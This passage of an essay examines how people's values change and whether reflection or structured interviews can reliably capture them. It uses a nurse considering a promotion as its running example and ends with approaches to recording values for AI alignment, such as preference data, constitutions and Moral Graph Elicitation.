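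Chang admits she can't explain what holds the parts of a value together. She compares them to jigsaw pieces that fit together because of the picture they form. *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* disputes her argument that rational choice needs such values. The proposal works well for honesty and tact, because the nurse who upset the thirsty man failed by a standard she already cared about. It helps less with her choice of career. "Helping sick people" covers both falls and fear, but she may find nothing in it that determines how they compare. She could say she wants whatever is best overall, but Chang points out that a phrase as general as "what one has most reason to do" only groups considerations together and cannot rank them.

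### Choosing before one can compare

So far the nurse has been looking back on changes in her values. When the hospital offers her the post, she has to decide before she knows what it is like to live by a manager's values. The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem prominent in *Transformative Experience* (2014).

Paul is interested in experiences that change people in two ways. An experience transforms a person epistemically if it teaches her what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian, since hearing that the fruit smells like dead rats doesn't tell anyone how it tastes. An experience transforms a person personally if it changes her core preferences. Paul thinks that having a first child does both.

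Standard decision theory tells people to estimate how good each outcome would be, multiply that by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. A prospective parent can't estimate how good parenthood would be for her if that depends on what it is like, which she can't know beforehand. Paul, quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Transformative Experience*, calls the problem "doubly serious" because the experience can also change the person's preferences. Even if she could foresee her life as a parent, she would not know whether to judge it by her current preferences or the ones she would acquire.

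The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* collects many replies to Paul. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling already knows a good deal about being a parent. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience, and argue that it would be rational to look. Paul answers that people want to make important choices authentically, based on how they themselves value the life in question, which they can't learn from other people's ratings.

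The nurse has watched managers at work for eleven years, so the post is a mild case. She could also ask nurses who moved into management whether they are glad they did. Suppose seven in ten say yes. Sarah Moss points out that a person can rely on such a figure only if she knows she isn't an exception. Those seven may have been eager to leave the ward, whereas this nurse has spent years turning down work that would take her away from patients.

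Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to find out who they would become. That may be a good reason to try something new, but it applies equally whether the change would make them better or worse people.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people usually acquire values by working at them over years, rather than through one big decision. She gives the example of a student who doesn't yet enjoy classical music but listens hard in a music appreciation class. If the student only wanted an easy credit, she would have no reason to listen so hard, and if she already loved the music, she wouldn't need the class. She listens because she senses that the music has a value she can't yet fully appreciate. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, because the person acts in anticipation of a better grasp of the value.

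On Callard's account, an aspirant treats the person she is trying to become as the standard and her present responses as immature. If the nurse shadowed a manager every Thursday, she might be bored by a budget meeting and take her boredom as a sign that she was missing something. She already understands part of what good management does for patients, so she would not be choosing blindly, and she would not need to predict how much her later self would enjoy it.

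This describes very well how people learn to love music, and it explains how someone can act rationally before she fully understands her reason. But she can be wrong about what she dimly senses. Suppose a new manager feels uneasy on the course that leaves people talking about patients as occupied beds. She could also tell herself that she doesn't see the point yet and must try harder. Her partial grasp of a reason makes it sensible to explore, but doesn't guarantee that there is something worth finding.

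### Giving each self a weight

Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, keeps the framework of decision theory but changes its inputs. He had spent more than a decade wondering whether to adopt a child, and knew that his values might change if he did. In a later blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he recommends that a person in this position treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values. For each possible future, the person calculates a weighted average of the values that the selves in that future would place on it. The person then chooses the future with the highest average, allowing for how likely each one is.

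Suppose the nurse considers two selves, her present one and the one she will be in five years. We can invent scores for how much each values what happens:

| Option | Present self | Self it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the ward | 8 | 7 |
| Take the promotion | 5 | 9 |

Let *w* be the weight of the later self, so that the present self has weight 1 − *w*. The averages are:

- Staying: 8(1 − *w*) + 7*w* = 8 − *w*
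- Promotion: 5(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 5 + 4*w*

Promotion wins if 5 + 4*w* is greater than 8 − *w*, or when *w* is greater than 0.6. With equal weights, staying wins by 7.5 to 7. If the later self has a weight of 0.7, promotion wins by 7.8 to 7.3.

The calculation assumes that the nurse knows which self each choice would produce. If she had only an even chance of becoming the manager who scores promotion at 9, and would otherwise become one who scores it at 4, the later self's expected score would be 6.5. Staying would then score higher whatever the weights. Pettigrew adds that the nurse must describe each future in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves cares about, because a vaguer description can change the result.

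The scores also have to be on the same scale. Pettigrew compares this to averaging temperatures, which makes no sense if some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. He measures how strongly a person wants something by the risks she would take to get it, but this method gives each self its own scale. The manager would make the same choices among gambles if we halved all her scores. Her 9 would then be 4.5, and staying would win at every weight.

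The economist John Harsanyi suggested putting two people on one scale by imagining being each of them and comparing. Paul denies that people can do this with a self they have not yet become. Pettigrew also considers setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but this would distort the other scores of anyone who can imagine a worse outcome than other people can. Pettigrew rejects the standard methods and proposes a related one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether any such comparison succeeds remains an open question.

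The approach also needs a way to choose the weights. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that he may lose his ideals. He asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he does. He would presumably give his later self a weight close to zero. The nurse may feel less strongly, but she can't use the calculation to decide whether 0.5 or 0.7 is right. Paul objects that the approach treats a person's future self like someone else whose interests she has to consider, when the nurse wanted to know whether that manager's life could be her own.

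Even with the right weights, the nurse could use the calculation only to work out which choice best served her selves, not whether her values had improved. A manager might score her job at 9 whether she had come to see patients as occupied beds or had discovered how much good a well-run department does. A person can also become less satisfied as her judgement improves. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who could write a novel that meets her present standards. But writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered, even if her new standards were better. The nurse could give less weight to a self whose values had become worse, but she would first have to know that they were worse.

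### Stories of progress

People can describe almost any change they go through as an improvement, so their doing so is weak evidence that they have improved. If the nurse goes into management and comes to like it, she will probably say that she used to think only about the patient in front of her and has grown up. If she stays and stops wanting promotion, she will probably say that she used to chase titles and has come to her senses.

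The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related tendency in how people think about the future. In work by Molouki, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels, people regarded unwanted changes to themselves as more drastic than welcome ones, apparently because they expect to develop for the better. This finding is about expectations, so it supports the worry about memories only indirectly. A more direct problem arises for the view that a nudge, which steers a person's choices without forbidding anything, is legitimate if she approves of it afterwards. In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses Paul and Cass Sunstein's joint objection that she may approve only because the nudge led to an experience that changed her values.

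Taylor's asymmetry answers part of this worry, because it requires more than approval after the change. Suppose the nurse returns from the course talking about occupied beds and says she used to be sentimental. The course corrected no error, since she already knew the hospital was short of beds and had not been mistaken about the patients. She has stopped noticing that they are frightened. Changing back would make her notice their fear again, and she could recognize that she had been overlooking it, because she still says that hospitals exist for patients. By Taylor's test, the change is therefore a loss, although she describes it as progress.

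The test is less decisive about her change from comfort to safety. On the ward she overlooked patients who fell when she wasn't there. She already cared about patients' safety, so she could recognize the omission once a manager explained it. But a manager who spent a night on the ward might also realize that she had forgotten how long an hour feels to a frightened patient. Because a change in either direction corrects an omission, the test doesn't show which value she should put first. It does show that a nurse who keeps both the falls and the fear in mind has improved on one who thinks of only one of them.

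People can also disagree about what counts as an omission. Taylor treats a change as a gain if it brings in a relevant consideration that the person had ignored. The altruist who becomes an egoist after reading Carlsmith's novel could say that he had been ignoring his own interests. His earlier self would answer that he knew about them and gave them the weight they deserved. To decide between them, we would need to know how much a person's own interests matter, which is what they disagree about.

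Even Pete's case is less clear than Taylor suggests. The idea that he felt cheated of his rights came from his parents, who put it that way to a social worker, and Pete now describes himself in the same words. Taylor takes this as a sign that Pete understands himself better. But Pete might say the same thing, and feel just as sure of it, if his parents really had favoured the younger children and had worn him down over several months.

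Taylor compares changes like Pete's to rubbing one's eyes and looking again at what seems to be a pink elephant. People trust the second look because they know how to get a better view, have done so thousands of times, and can walk over and try to touch the elephant. Pete has much less basis for trusting his new view. To find out whether he was wrong to feel cheated, he would do better to ask an aunt how his parents treated each child than to rely on his sense that he has grown up.

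## What happens when people reflect

Pete trusts his new view of his childhood because he thinks he reached it by seeing more clearly. Theories of reflective endorsement rely on reflection in a similar way. Most assume that a person who examines a value knows which value it is, that putting her reasons into words brings her closer to what she cares about, and that careful thought makes her less dependent on accidents such as whom she spoke to first. Psychologists have tested versions of these assumptions, but mostly on political opinions, moral puzzles and consumer goods, and not on values that people have lived by for years.

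### Defending an answer one never gave

Suppose the nurse ranked advancement first, but the hospital mixes up two survey forms and a researcher asks her why she ranked time with patients first. We would expect her to point out the mistake.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) set up mistakes of this kind. They recruited 160 people walking through a park and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles, for instance that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated current issues, for instance that governments should not monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

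The questionnaire was designed to secretly reverse some of each participant's answers. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When the participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each participant to read three answers aloud, two of them reversed, and to explain them. He also restated each answer ("so you do agree that...") in case the participant had misread it.

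Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch "choice blindness." Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. Three raters who did not know the original answers then read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53% of the participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once.

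People with extreme ratings noticed the reversals more often, but even when their answers were at the very ends of the scale, they missed almost a third. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general noticed no more reversals than anyone else, but politically active people noticed more of the reversals on current issues.

The experiment tests the assumption that someone who gives clear, fluent reasons for an answer is telling us why she gave it. Here the reasons could not explain why participants gave the answers, because they were defending answers they had not given. Hall and colleagues consider two drastic conclusions, that most people have no real attitudes or that most attitude scales are meaningless, but are reluctant to accept either. They had chosen issues that Swedes were debating at the time and used an ordinary scale.

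A more modest explanation accounts for much of this result. Most participants probably knew arguments on each side of the surveillance debate, and they had no reason to distrust a page with their own pen marks on it. They could therefore find reasons for whichever answer they thought they had given. If so, the result gives less reason to doubt people's deepest convictions, but it is just as much a problem for anyone who treats a good explanation as evidence of a conviction.

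*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no sign that its young participants were better at noticing switches in matters that concerned them personally. It also describes the first choice blindness experiment, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then had to explain their choice while holding the other photograph. They missed 87% of the switches at the time. But choosing a photograph is quite different from choosing a career. The nurse would very likely notice if someone told her she had accepted a post she had refused, though she might be less likely to notice if someone moved one item on a list of a dozen that she had ranked in five minutes.

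### Whether the change lasts

Charles Taylor thought putting an evaluation into words can alter it. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested a similar idea in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), which examined what happens to people's opinions after they defend views that were not their own.

Participants in one experiment marked on a tablet how far they agreed with twelve proposals, such as putting the state back in charge of Swedish elementary schools. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person. The software had moved two of these across the midpoint, so that a supporter appeared to be an opponent or the reverse. Everyone had to confirm each answer, and half also had to explain it. Everyone could press a button to change an answer. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once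 more after about a week.

Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers in the first experiment, which had 140 people, and 50% in the second, which repeated the first with 232. After accepting an altered answer, they usually gave their next rating on the same side of the scale as that answer (73% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second). After a week, these figures had dropped to 41% and 47%. Only 12% to 17% of the unaltered answers had crossed the midpoint by then through ordinary drift in opinion.

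Having to give reasons seemed to make the change larger. The combined estimates from both experiments imply that people who accepted a false answer and only confirmed it moved about 20 points on a 100-point scale, and those who also explained it moved about 30. A week later the shifts were about 10 and 20 points. The experimenters did not argue for any position, so participants had only their own arguments to persuade them. An interviewer who took a side, whether a person or a language model, might well move people further.

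This comparison may be biased, however, because participants who had to explain their answers corrected slightly more of the false ones. The people in that group who still accepted false answers may therefore have held weaker opinions to begin with. When Strandberg and colleagues counted all the altered answers, corrected or not, explaining made no statistically significant difference in either experiment. People who talked for longer about a false answer they had accepted also did not shift their opinions detectably more than people who talked briefly.

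The evidence that the false answers themselves had a lasting effect is stronger, because the software altered answers chosen at random. Within minutes, altered answers had moved 12 or 13 points further than unaltered ones, and the difference was still about 5 to 7 points after a week. These averages include the answers that participants corrected.

Other experiments have had mixed results on how far such changes go. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) used faces and found that the change in preference had disappeared a week later. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers during a Swedish election campaign to place them in the opposite political camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and almost half of them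 were then willing to consider switching coalition. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, found no change in how people intended to vote. Its participants were also less confident about altered answers than about their own, even when they had not noticed the alteration, so they may have sensed the change at some level. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback could make people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment.

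So an opinion can stay the same for a week when nobody interferes with it, yet change when the person comes to believe that she already holds a different one. A researcher who surveyed the nurse twice and got the same ranking would know that it was not a passing mood, but not whether it would change if the nurse had to explain it to someone who had misread it.

### Reasons for liking a poster

In another set of experiments, researchers asked participants to think about why they liked things, without deceiving them about what they had chosen. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that students who analysed why they liked various strawberry jams agreed less with expert ratings than students who just tasted the jams. In a second study, 243 students rated college courses, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion.

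One could object that a person has no reason to like the jam that experts like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore compared people's choices with how they themselves later felt about them. They showed five posters to 43 female students at the University of Virginia. Two were of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their choice of degree and their career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and, with nobody watching, picked one to take home as an unexpected gift.

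Of the 21 women who had not given reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About three and a half weeks later, the experimenters telephoned most of the women and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied on average (−0.26 against 0.26 in standard scores), although they had liked their posters just as much when they chose them.

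Wilson and colleagues think the women had trouble saying what was good about a Monet, but could easily say that a cat was funny. The women wrote down the reasons that came to mind, adopted the attitude those reasons implied, and chose by it. Once the poster was on the wall, they stopped analysing it and went back to their usual way of looking at pictures. The effect was strongest among women who had taken few art courses, which fits the idea that people with little practice in a subject find it harder to put their real reasons into words.

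This study tests the assumption that articulating one's reasons brings out what one cares about. Its evidence against that assumption is suggestive but thin. Forty-three people is a small sample, and only seven of the women the experimenters reached by telephone had chosen a humorous poster. One result also fits poorly with the explanation that analysis did harm by leading people to the wrong poster. Women who gave reasons and still chose a painting ended up less satisfied than women who chose a painting without giving reasons.

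A poster is also a special case, because its owner mainly wants to enjoy looking at it. The nurse might be less happy on the ward than she would have been in management and still think she chose well. Wilson and colleagues say that examining one's reasons can be good when the original feeling is bad, as with racial prejudice. They add that dwelling on a feeling without trying to explain it does not disrupt people's attitudes in the same way, and that people are unlikely to be wrong about why they like a can opener.

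Even so, like the women who knew little about art, the nurse can put some of her reasons into words more easily than others. The post's advantages, such as the salary, the regular hours and a say in staffing, are easy to list. What she gets from sitting with a frightened man is harder to say, and she may come out with something flat like "it's rewarding". If she lists the reasons for each option, the post will probably have the longer list. Her eleven years of nursing should protect her somewhat, but she may have had very little practice at explaining what she gets from it.

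### Philosophers told to reflect

Training in philosophy may not make people better at reflecting. Professional philosophers ought to be the best subjects for a test of reflective equilibrium, because they spend their careers comparing cases and principles. But in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which people read moral puzzles influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced other academics and non-academics. The order even seemed to influence which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

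Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to remove the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of each group to consider arguments on both sides, and to imagine variants of each case and other ways of describing it. These participants also had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first moral puzzle, compared with 49 for the others.

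The puzzles were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, they can stop it by shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In Drop, they can use a lever to drop the victim onto the track. Many people think it is worse to push the hiker than to throw the switch, but fewer think so if they have just thought about the hiker. Among participants who read Push and Switch, 24% rated the two acts equally good or bad when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first.

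The order in which the cases were presented affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. This was also true of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, who claimed expertise on it, or who said they had a settled opinion before they started. The effect looked larger, if anything, among ethics specialists, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Telling people to reflect didn't reduce the order effect either. It did lead them to distinguish between the two acts more often. In the reflective group, 39% rated both acts the same, compared with 54% of the people who answered at their own pace.

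The participants also answered questions about a disaster, which in one version is a disease that will kill 800 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, while another has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same choice in terms of how many would die. Among philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when they read about deaths and only 32% when they read about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

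These answers could be rational if, as David Mandel has suggested, people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme more attractive under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same influence on the second problem people read, but those answers shifted towards the ones people gave under the opposite wording. They leave open that another defence might succeed.

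Their results test the assumption that careful thought frees people from influences they would reject if they noticed them. They also test the suggestion that people who know about order effects can compensate for them. Most of these philosophers knew about framing effects, but knowing about them didn't help. A manager could tell the nurse that a second nurse on the night shift would prevent six falls a year, or that six more people will fall each year if nobody takes the post. She might know that the two statements are equivalent and still feel more pressure from the second wording.

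In the earlier study, philosophers who read Switch first were more likely to say that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect (62% against 46%), but this effect did not appear in the later study (59% against 62%). Only 66 of the philosophers who had not heard of such research took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show which result was right. For now, the evidence that order sways judgements about cases is much stronger than the evidence that it sways judgements about principles.

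A later online study, described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, had somewhat more favorable results for philosophers. It adapted five well-known biases to moral scenarios. In one, a shark is swimming towards five people, and the question mentions either how many a rescuer would save or how many would die. Expert ethicists still showed some of the biases, but they did slightly better than laypeople in some cases.

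### A weekend of discussion

The people in these experiments mostly reflected alone and for a few minutes. In September 2019, researchers from Stanford University and their partners brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to Texas for a long weekend. The event, called America in One Room, was a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin devised to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had a good chance to consider the issues. The participants read balanced briefing papers on immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, discussed these issues in small mixed groups with moderators, and put questions to experts from different sides. A control group stayed at home and answered the same survey questions as the participants before and after the event.

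In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin and colleagues reported that, compared with the control group, participants' opinions on the most divisive proposals moved a long way, generally towards those of the other party, and participants came to feel more warmly about that party's supporters. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to return fell from about 80% to about 40%. Democratic support for some expensive new programmes also fell.

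Earlier psychologists would not have predicted this. Strandberg and colleagues mention experiments from the 1960s onwards in which groups that had to agree on a position often settled on one more extreme than the average of their members' starting views. The Texas groups did not have to agree on anything, their members disagreed from the start, and a moderator made sure everyone spoke. Whether discussion drives people apart or brings them together therefore seems to depend heavily on how organizers set it up, and their choices embody a view about what good reflection is.

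A follow-up a year later, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), compared the two groups again. Deliberators differed from the control group in their voting intentions and in their voting, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to a lasting increase in political engagement. But people can follow the news more closely and vote differently without keeping the opinions on immigration they held at the end of the weekend, and those opinions matter more to the question of retention than their interest in politics.

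America in One Room tests whether discussion under good conditions changes what people think, and its control group provides strong evidence that it does. The study can't show which part of the experience was responsible, because participants received information, heard arguments, met people unlike themselves and spent several days being treated as if their opinions mattered. A Republican who dropped the demand for forced return might have learned how the immigration system works. She might also have found it uncomfortable to defend the demand in front of a woman whose parents it would have affected. Some people would call the second change an insight into what the policy means, others would call it social pressure, and the study's design gives no way to decide between them.

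### Seeing one's own values in other people

People often feel sure they know what somebody else would think after reflecting, even when it is unclear. Friends may tell the nurse that, deep down, she isn't a manager. They assume that an observer can tell which of a person's desires are really hers.

For *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked participants to read about people who had changed their behaviour and say how much the change reflected the person's true self. Participants were more likely to see the true self in a change for the better than in a change for the worse. In a second study, liberals and conservatives read about changes on which their moral views differed, and each group tended to see the true self in the changes it approved of.

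A third study tested whether people simply identify the true self with feelings, or with considered beliefs. Some participants read about a man who was attracted to other men but believed that acting on it was wrong. Others read about a man who believed that homosexuality was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. Liberals and conservatives again disagreed about the man's true self in line with their own values, and it made little difference whether the attitude they approved of was a feeling or a belief. In 2018, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found the same belief in a good true self in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity.

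These studies give a reason to be careful with some of the examples that philosophers use. They concern what people say about strangers in short stories, and they don't show that nobody has a true self or that observers are always wrong about it. Most modern readers feel that Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim is the real Huck and that his conscience came from the slave-holders. They may be right, but readers who hate slavery would be inclined to feel this either way. A slave-holder reading the same chapter would probably have said that the real Huck was the honest boy who meant to turn Jim in.

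Christman, Watson and Frankfurt all give criteria that don't mention whether a desire is good, and these studies are a good reason to use such criteria. An observer who skips them and asks what the nurse would really want is likely to report what she herself thinks a nurse should want. An observer who admires vocation will think the nurse's unease about the post comes from her deeper self, while one who admires ambition will put it down to nerves.

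### What better conditions would have to show

A defender of reflective endorsement can answer that most of these experiments have little to do with reflection. Fifteen seconds is too little time to reflect, a park is a poor place to think about war and surveillance, and the choice of a poster has low stakes. Philosophers who talk about what a person would endorse usually have in mind someone who is calm, well informed and takes her time.

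Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, gives a version of this answer on behalf of moral philosophers. He argues that their expertise with thought experiments shows when they consider a case in its theoretical context and alongside other relevant cases, so we should not expect them to react better than anyone else to an isolated story. They also revise their first verdicts when a principle or a colleague's criticism gives them reason to, and an experiment that records only first verdicts will miss these revisions. *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples* (Byrd, 2025) offers some indirect support for the idea that working through cases improves how people think. Participants did better on a test of reflective reasoning if they had first made decisions about philosophical thought experiments, although Byrd warns that detecting such effects can depend on data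 quality.

The answer is a good one, but it fits some of the evidence better than the rest. More reflection of the same kind may not be enough. Many of the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study had thought about the trolley problem for years, and those who reported a stable opinion were as easily swayed as those who did not. Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which analysing their reasons on four separate occasions changed people's attitudes about as much as doing so once.

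Dismissing the experiments as too hurried to show ideal reflection protects the theory but weakens the survey. Survey respondents aren't given a fortnight, balanced briefing papers and a patient friend either. The nurse filled in her form under conditions much closer to those in the park than to those philosophers describe, so if haste makes the experiments a bad guide to ideal reflection, it makes her form a bad guide too.

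Defenders still have to say what they would count as success, and they should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise they can dismiss any process with an unwelcome outcome as a poor one. Good conditions should, among other things, reduce the influence of accidents. Suppose a hundred nurses are considering management posts. Half of them, chosen at random, talk to ward colleagues first, and the other half talk to managers first. Within each half, some get an afternoon to think it over, and others get two weeks and an experienced adviser. If the order matters as much after two weeks as after an afternoon, the extra time and advice have not reduced its influence, even if the nurses feel sure of themselves. If it matters much less, the longer process has passed one test, but it could still have failed in another way, for instance if the adviser nudged everybody in the same direction.

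Good conditions should also produce values that last beyond the conversation. The women who chose a cat poster were satisfied with their reasons at the time but seem to have dropped them within a month. But lasting is not enough, since some of Strandberg and colleagues' participants still held opinions a week later that software had led them to adopt. It would be more informative to explain the trick to such a person, remind her of her original answer, and ask which opinion she wants to keep. She might say that the trick made her think, and that she now prefers the opinion she was tricked into defending. On Christman's account, that opinion would count as her own, provided that she could still question it and did not feel alienated from it once she knew where it came from.

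## Recording values through interviews

Suppose the nurse decides, after two weeks of talking to colleagues and managers, to stay on the ward. Somebody has to write down her conclusion before a researcher or an AI developer can use it. A developer could record that she prefers the ward to the post, copy out a sentence of hers such as "patients come first", or interview her about what she looks for when she makes choices like this one and list her answers. All three records would be accurate, but they would preserve very different amounts of what she thinks.

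Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that preferences and loose text are both poor records of what people value. They propose structured records instead, which they call thick models of value. They want AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies and markets, to serve the same values, but they think values get lost in passing from one to the next. For example, a person's wish for real connection with other people becomes "daily active users" to a social media company and quarterly revenue to its investors.

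### Preferences and loose text

Developers mostly train language models to behave well by using preference comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people chose. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), this approach assumes that preferences represent values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that training on such data is a sound way to make AI safe. Current methods also treat preferences as fixed and much the same from person to person.

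Edelman and colleagues object that a preference can have any source. In their example, someone puts her career before her relationships, and her choice looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from other people. The nurse's survey answer has the same problem because it included no reasons.

Economists and philosophers have tried to correct preferences, for instance by excluding choices caused by addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that every such correction requires a judgement that can't be derived from the preferences themselves, such as which influences count as distortions or how much information is enough. Even choosing interview questions requires some idea of what values are. An interviewer who wants to know whether the nurse values integrity might ask what she does when the truth would hurt, but choosing that question requires a rough idea of integrity.

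This is right, but it applies to thick models too. Anyone who separates values from cravings and social pressure has to judge which is which. Edelman and colleagues accept this, and want to make the judgement openly so that other people can dispute it.

They also object that a ranking cannot record reasons. Suppose one group ranks free speech above removing harmful posts because open argument helps people find the truth, and another ranks removal higher because abuse threatens people's dignity and safety. The groups could argue about this, but their rankings make it look like a difference in taste. Likewise, a society that came to reject slavery would appear only to have changed its preferences. *Accounting for Context* (2026) similarly criticizes research that treats ethical theories only as orderings of options, which leaves out how each theory supports its verdicts.

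A defender of preferences could include the reasons in the options. The nurse's survey could have listed "promotion, so that I can improve night staffing" and "promotion, so that I outrank my colleagues" as separate options for her to rank. Edelman and colleagues think this would take too many options to be practical. That is true of a complete list, but even two or three such options would have improved her survey a good deal.

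People can give any reason in free text. Developers already use it in "constitutions", which are lists of principles that a language model consults to judge its own answers. But words like "helpful" can be interpreted in many ways. If a student asks a helpful chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, it could supply them so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas and let her work out the answers. If the developers add "but be safe" after something goes wrong, they can't predict how the chatbot will combine the two instructions. When members of the public write the principles, Edelman and colleagues find that some are too vague to use ("The AI should be fun") and others are slogans that may only show which side the writer is on. If a person arrives at her statement during a long conversation with an AI, parts of it may be suggestions from the AI that she simply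 accepted.

"Patients come first" is vague in the same way. The nurse could say it when turning down the post, and so could a manager who cuts bedside hours to pay for a second nurse at night.

### What a thick model builds in

Philosophers call "good" a thin term because it evaluates something without describing it much, and "cruel" a thick term because it does both. Edelman and colleagues borrow the word for records that commit themselves to what sort of thing a value is. They compare this to grammar, which limits how people put sentences together without telling them what to say. Researchers can impose such limits in four ways, and can combine them:

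- They can restrict what counts as a value, for instance to things a person considers part of living well. "Acquiring wealth" would fail if she wanted wealth only for the sake of something else.
- They can require a link with practice. A person must have come to the value by dealing with real situations, or a community must actually follow the norm.
- They can require that the value prove itself from many standpoints, as honesty does, or that nobody could reasonably reject it.
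- They can require a new value to improve on an old one, by correcting an omission, as in Taylor's account of moral argument, or by showing when each of two conflicting values should come first, as Chang's comprehensive values do.

For the nurse, the records might look like this:

| Record | What it might contain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | She ranks the ward above the post | Whether she is devoted, frightened of change or guilty about her colleagues |
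| Free text | "Patients come first" | Which patients, and at whose expense |
| Structured list of what she attends to | Patients who have nobody with them, and signs that someone is too scared to ask for help | How much these count against falls on the night shift |

The comparison with grammar makes the approach sound more neutral than it is, because a limit on form can also exclude some content. For example, someone who believes that abortion is always wrong holds a prohibition, and it isn't obvious how to express a prohibition as a list of things to pay attention to.

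Edelman and colleagues also compare thick models to type systems in programming languages, which automatically reject certain faulty programs. No automatic check can determine whether the nurse wants something for its own sake. She has to judge that herself, or a language model has to guess it from her answers. A structured list is more specific than a slogan, but it still has some of the problems of text because any model that uses it must interpret its words.

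Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and say that few implementations exist. Their most detailed example is an experiment that three of them ran.

### From a slogan to a card

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure designed to produce a record that developers could use to steer a language model. OpenAI funded the work. Each participant chose one of three questions someone might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to manage a ten-year-old who spends all his time at the computer and won't do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The participant then said what ChatGPT should consider when replying.

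When asked about their values, most people start with a rule, a goal or a slogan. A chatbot built on GPT-4 tried to help them move from that to the things they would pay attention to when choosing. It could ask about these directly, or ask what good thing a rule was meant to protect. If a participant couldn't answer, it could ask about a time when she had lived by the value or, if she had no such story, about someone she admired.

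Suppose the trial had included a question from someone in the nurse's position, and our nurse had typed "People with her experience ought to move up." The chatbot might have asked what moving up makes possible. She might have said that managers get listened to, and then remembered a night when she was alone with two patients who both needed her, on a rota written by someone who had never worked nights. By then she would be talking about whether decision-makers have seen the ward, rather than about promotion.

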